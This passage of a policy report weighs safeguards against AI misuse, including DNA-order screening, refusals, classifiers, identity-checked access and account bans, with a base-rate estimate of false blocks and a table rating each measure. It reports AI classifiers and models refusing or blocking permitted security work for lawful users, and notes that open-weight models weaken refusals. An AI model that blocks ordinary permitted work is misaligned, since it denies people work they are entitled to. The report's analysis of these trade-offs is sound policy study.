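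Checks like these are unusually attractive because they guard against rare disasters while affecting relatively few people. Researchers who study dangerous organisms may have to wait longer and provide more documents, but most biologists order nothing that would raise concern. The benefit depends on how many suppliers take part, which is the main argument for making the checks compulsory. The checks' effectiveness is hard to measure because real attempts are rare.

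Refusals are also easier to justify in biology than in hacking. Millions of programmers and security workers have lawful reasons to ask about software flaws, while far fewer people need detailed help with a dangerous virus. A single determined novice could also do much more harm in biology. But open-weight models weaken refusals in both fields, and Epoch AI's estimate of a six- to seven-month delay applies only to hacking, so the delay in biology could be longer or shorter.

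### What lawful users lose

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its general models block most cybersecurity work, and says the company is trying to reduce mistaken blocks on ordinary secure programming. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), van de Meer, a German security blogger, describes one such interruption. A classifier stopped an answer in Claude Code, and a weaker model took over. A notice said that the safeguards can flag work unrelated to cybersecurity. Van de Meer applied for verification and had access the same day.

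Anthropic's Red Team tier accepts only organisations, so a penetration tester who works alone can't join it. People without a suitable identity document can't join at all. The model may refuse permitted work even for approved users.

Mistaken blocks can easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose one in 1,000 security requests is malicious, and a classifier blocks 90 per cent of malicious requests and 2 per cent of lawful ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 900 malicious and 19,980 lawful ones, or about 22 lawful requests for every malicious one. The classifier does more harm than good if the average mistaken block causes more than about 1/22 of the harm that the average correct block prevents.

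Many mistaken blocks delay a programmer by only a few minutes, but others could leave open a flaw that attackers later use against thousands of people, which would raise q for the offenders the classifier is meant to stop. This trade-off gets worse as open-weight models improve, because refusals then hinder attackers less but still hinder defenders whose employers permit only approved commercial models. Verifying users quickly reduces this harm without giving everyone the same help.

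### Safeguards by type of offender

| Safeguard | Terms it mainly changes | Effect on novices | Effect on experts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Raise c, lower q | Strong while no similar unrestricted model is within reach | Mostly lost time, but more if they depend on a closed agent | Trials and forum complaints, no count of crimes prevented |
| Account bans | Lower n | May make them give up | Interrupt operations that depend on the model | 832 bans, later behaviour unknown |
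| Identity checks and trusted access | Raise p and c | Strong for the restricted model | Moderate, weaker against states and people with stolen access | Design of the schemes, little on results |
| Staged release | Lowers q for a time | Delays new abilities | Delays new abilities | Many flaws found, too little reduction in risk so far |
| Fast patching | Lowers q | Strong | Moderate, because they can look for new flaws | AWS's case and the Firefox experiment |
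| Payment delays and bank liability | Lower k, and L if victims recover money | Strong for bank transfers | Strong for bank transfers, weak for cryptocurrency | Mainly economic reasoning |
| Checks on DNA orders | Lower q | Potentially strong | Probably weaker | Mainly reasoning, since attempts are rare |
| Legal warnings | Raise the p people have in mind, or change their view of the offence | Strong where they think the offence is trivial | Little | One British advertising campaign |
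| Takedowns of crime services | Lower n and q, raise c | Strong but often temporary | Loss of income for sellers | Falls in booter attacks lasting weeks |
| Action against scam compounds | Lowers n and k, raises c | Frees captive workers | Strongest if it removes specialists or seizes money | Interviews about how compounds work, no measured effect |
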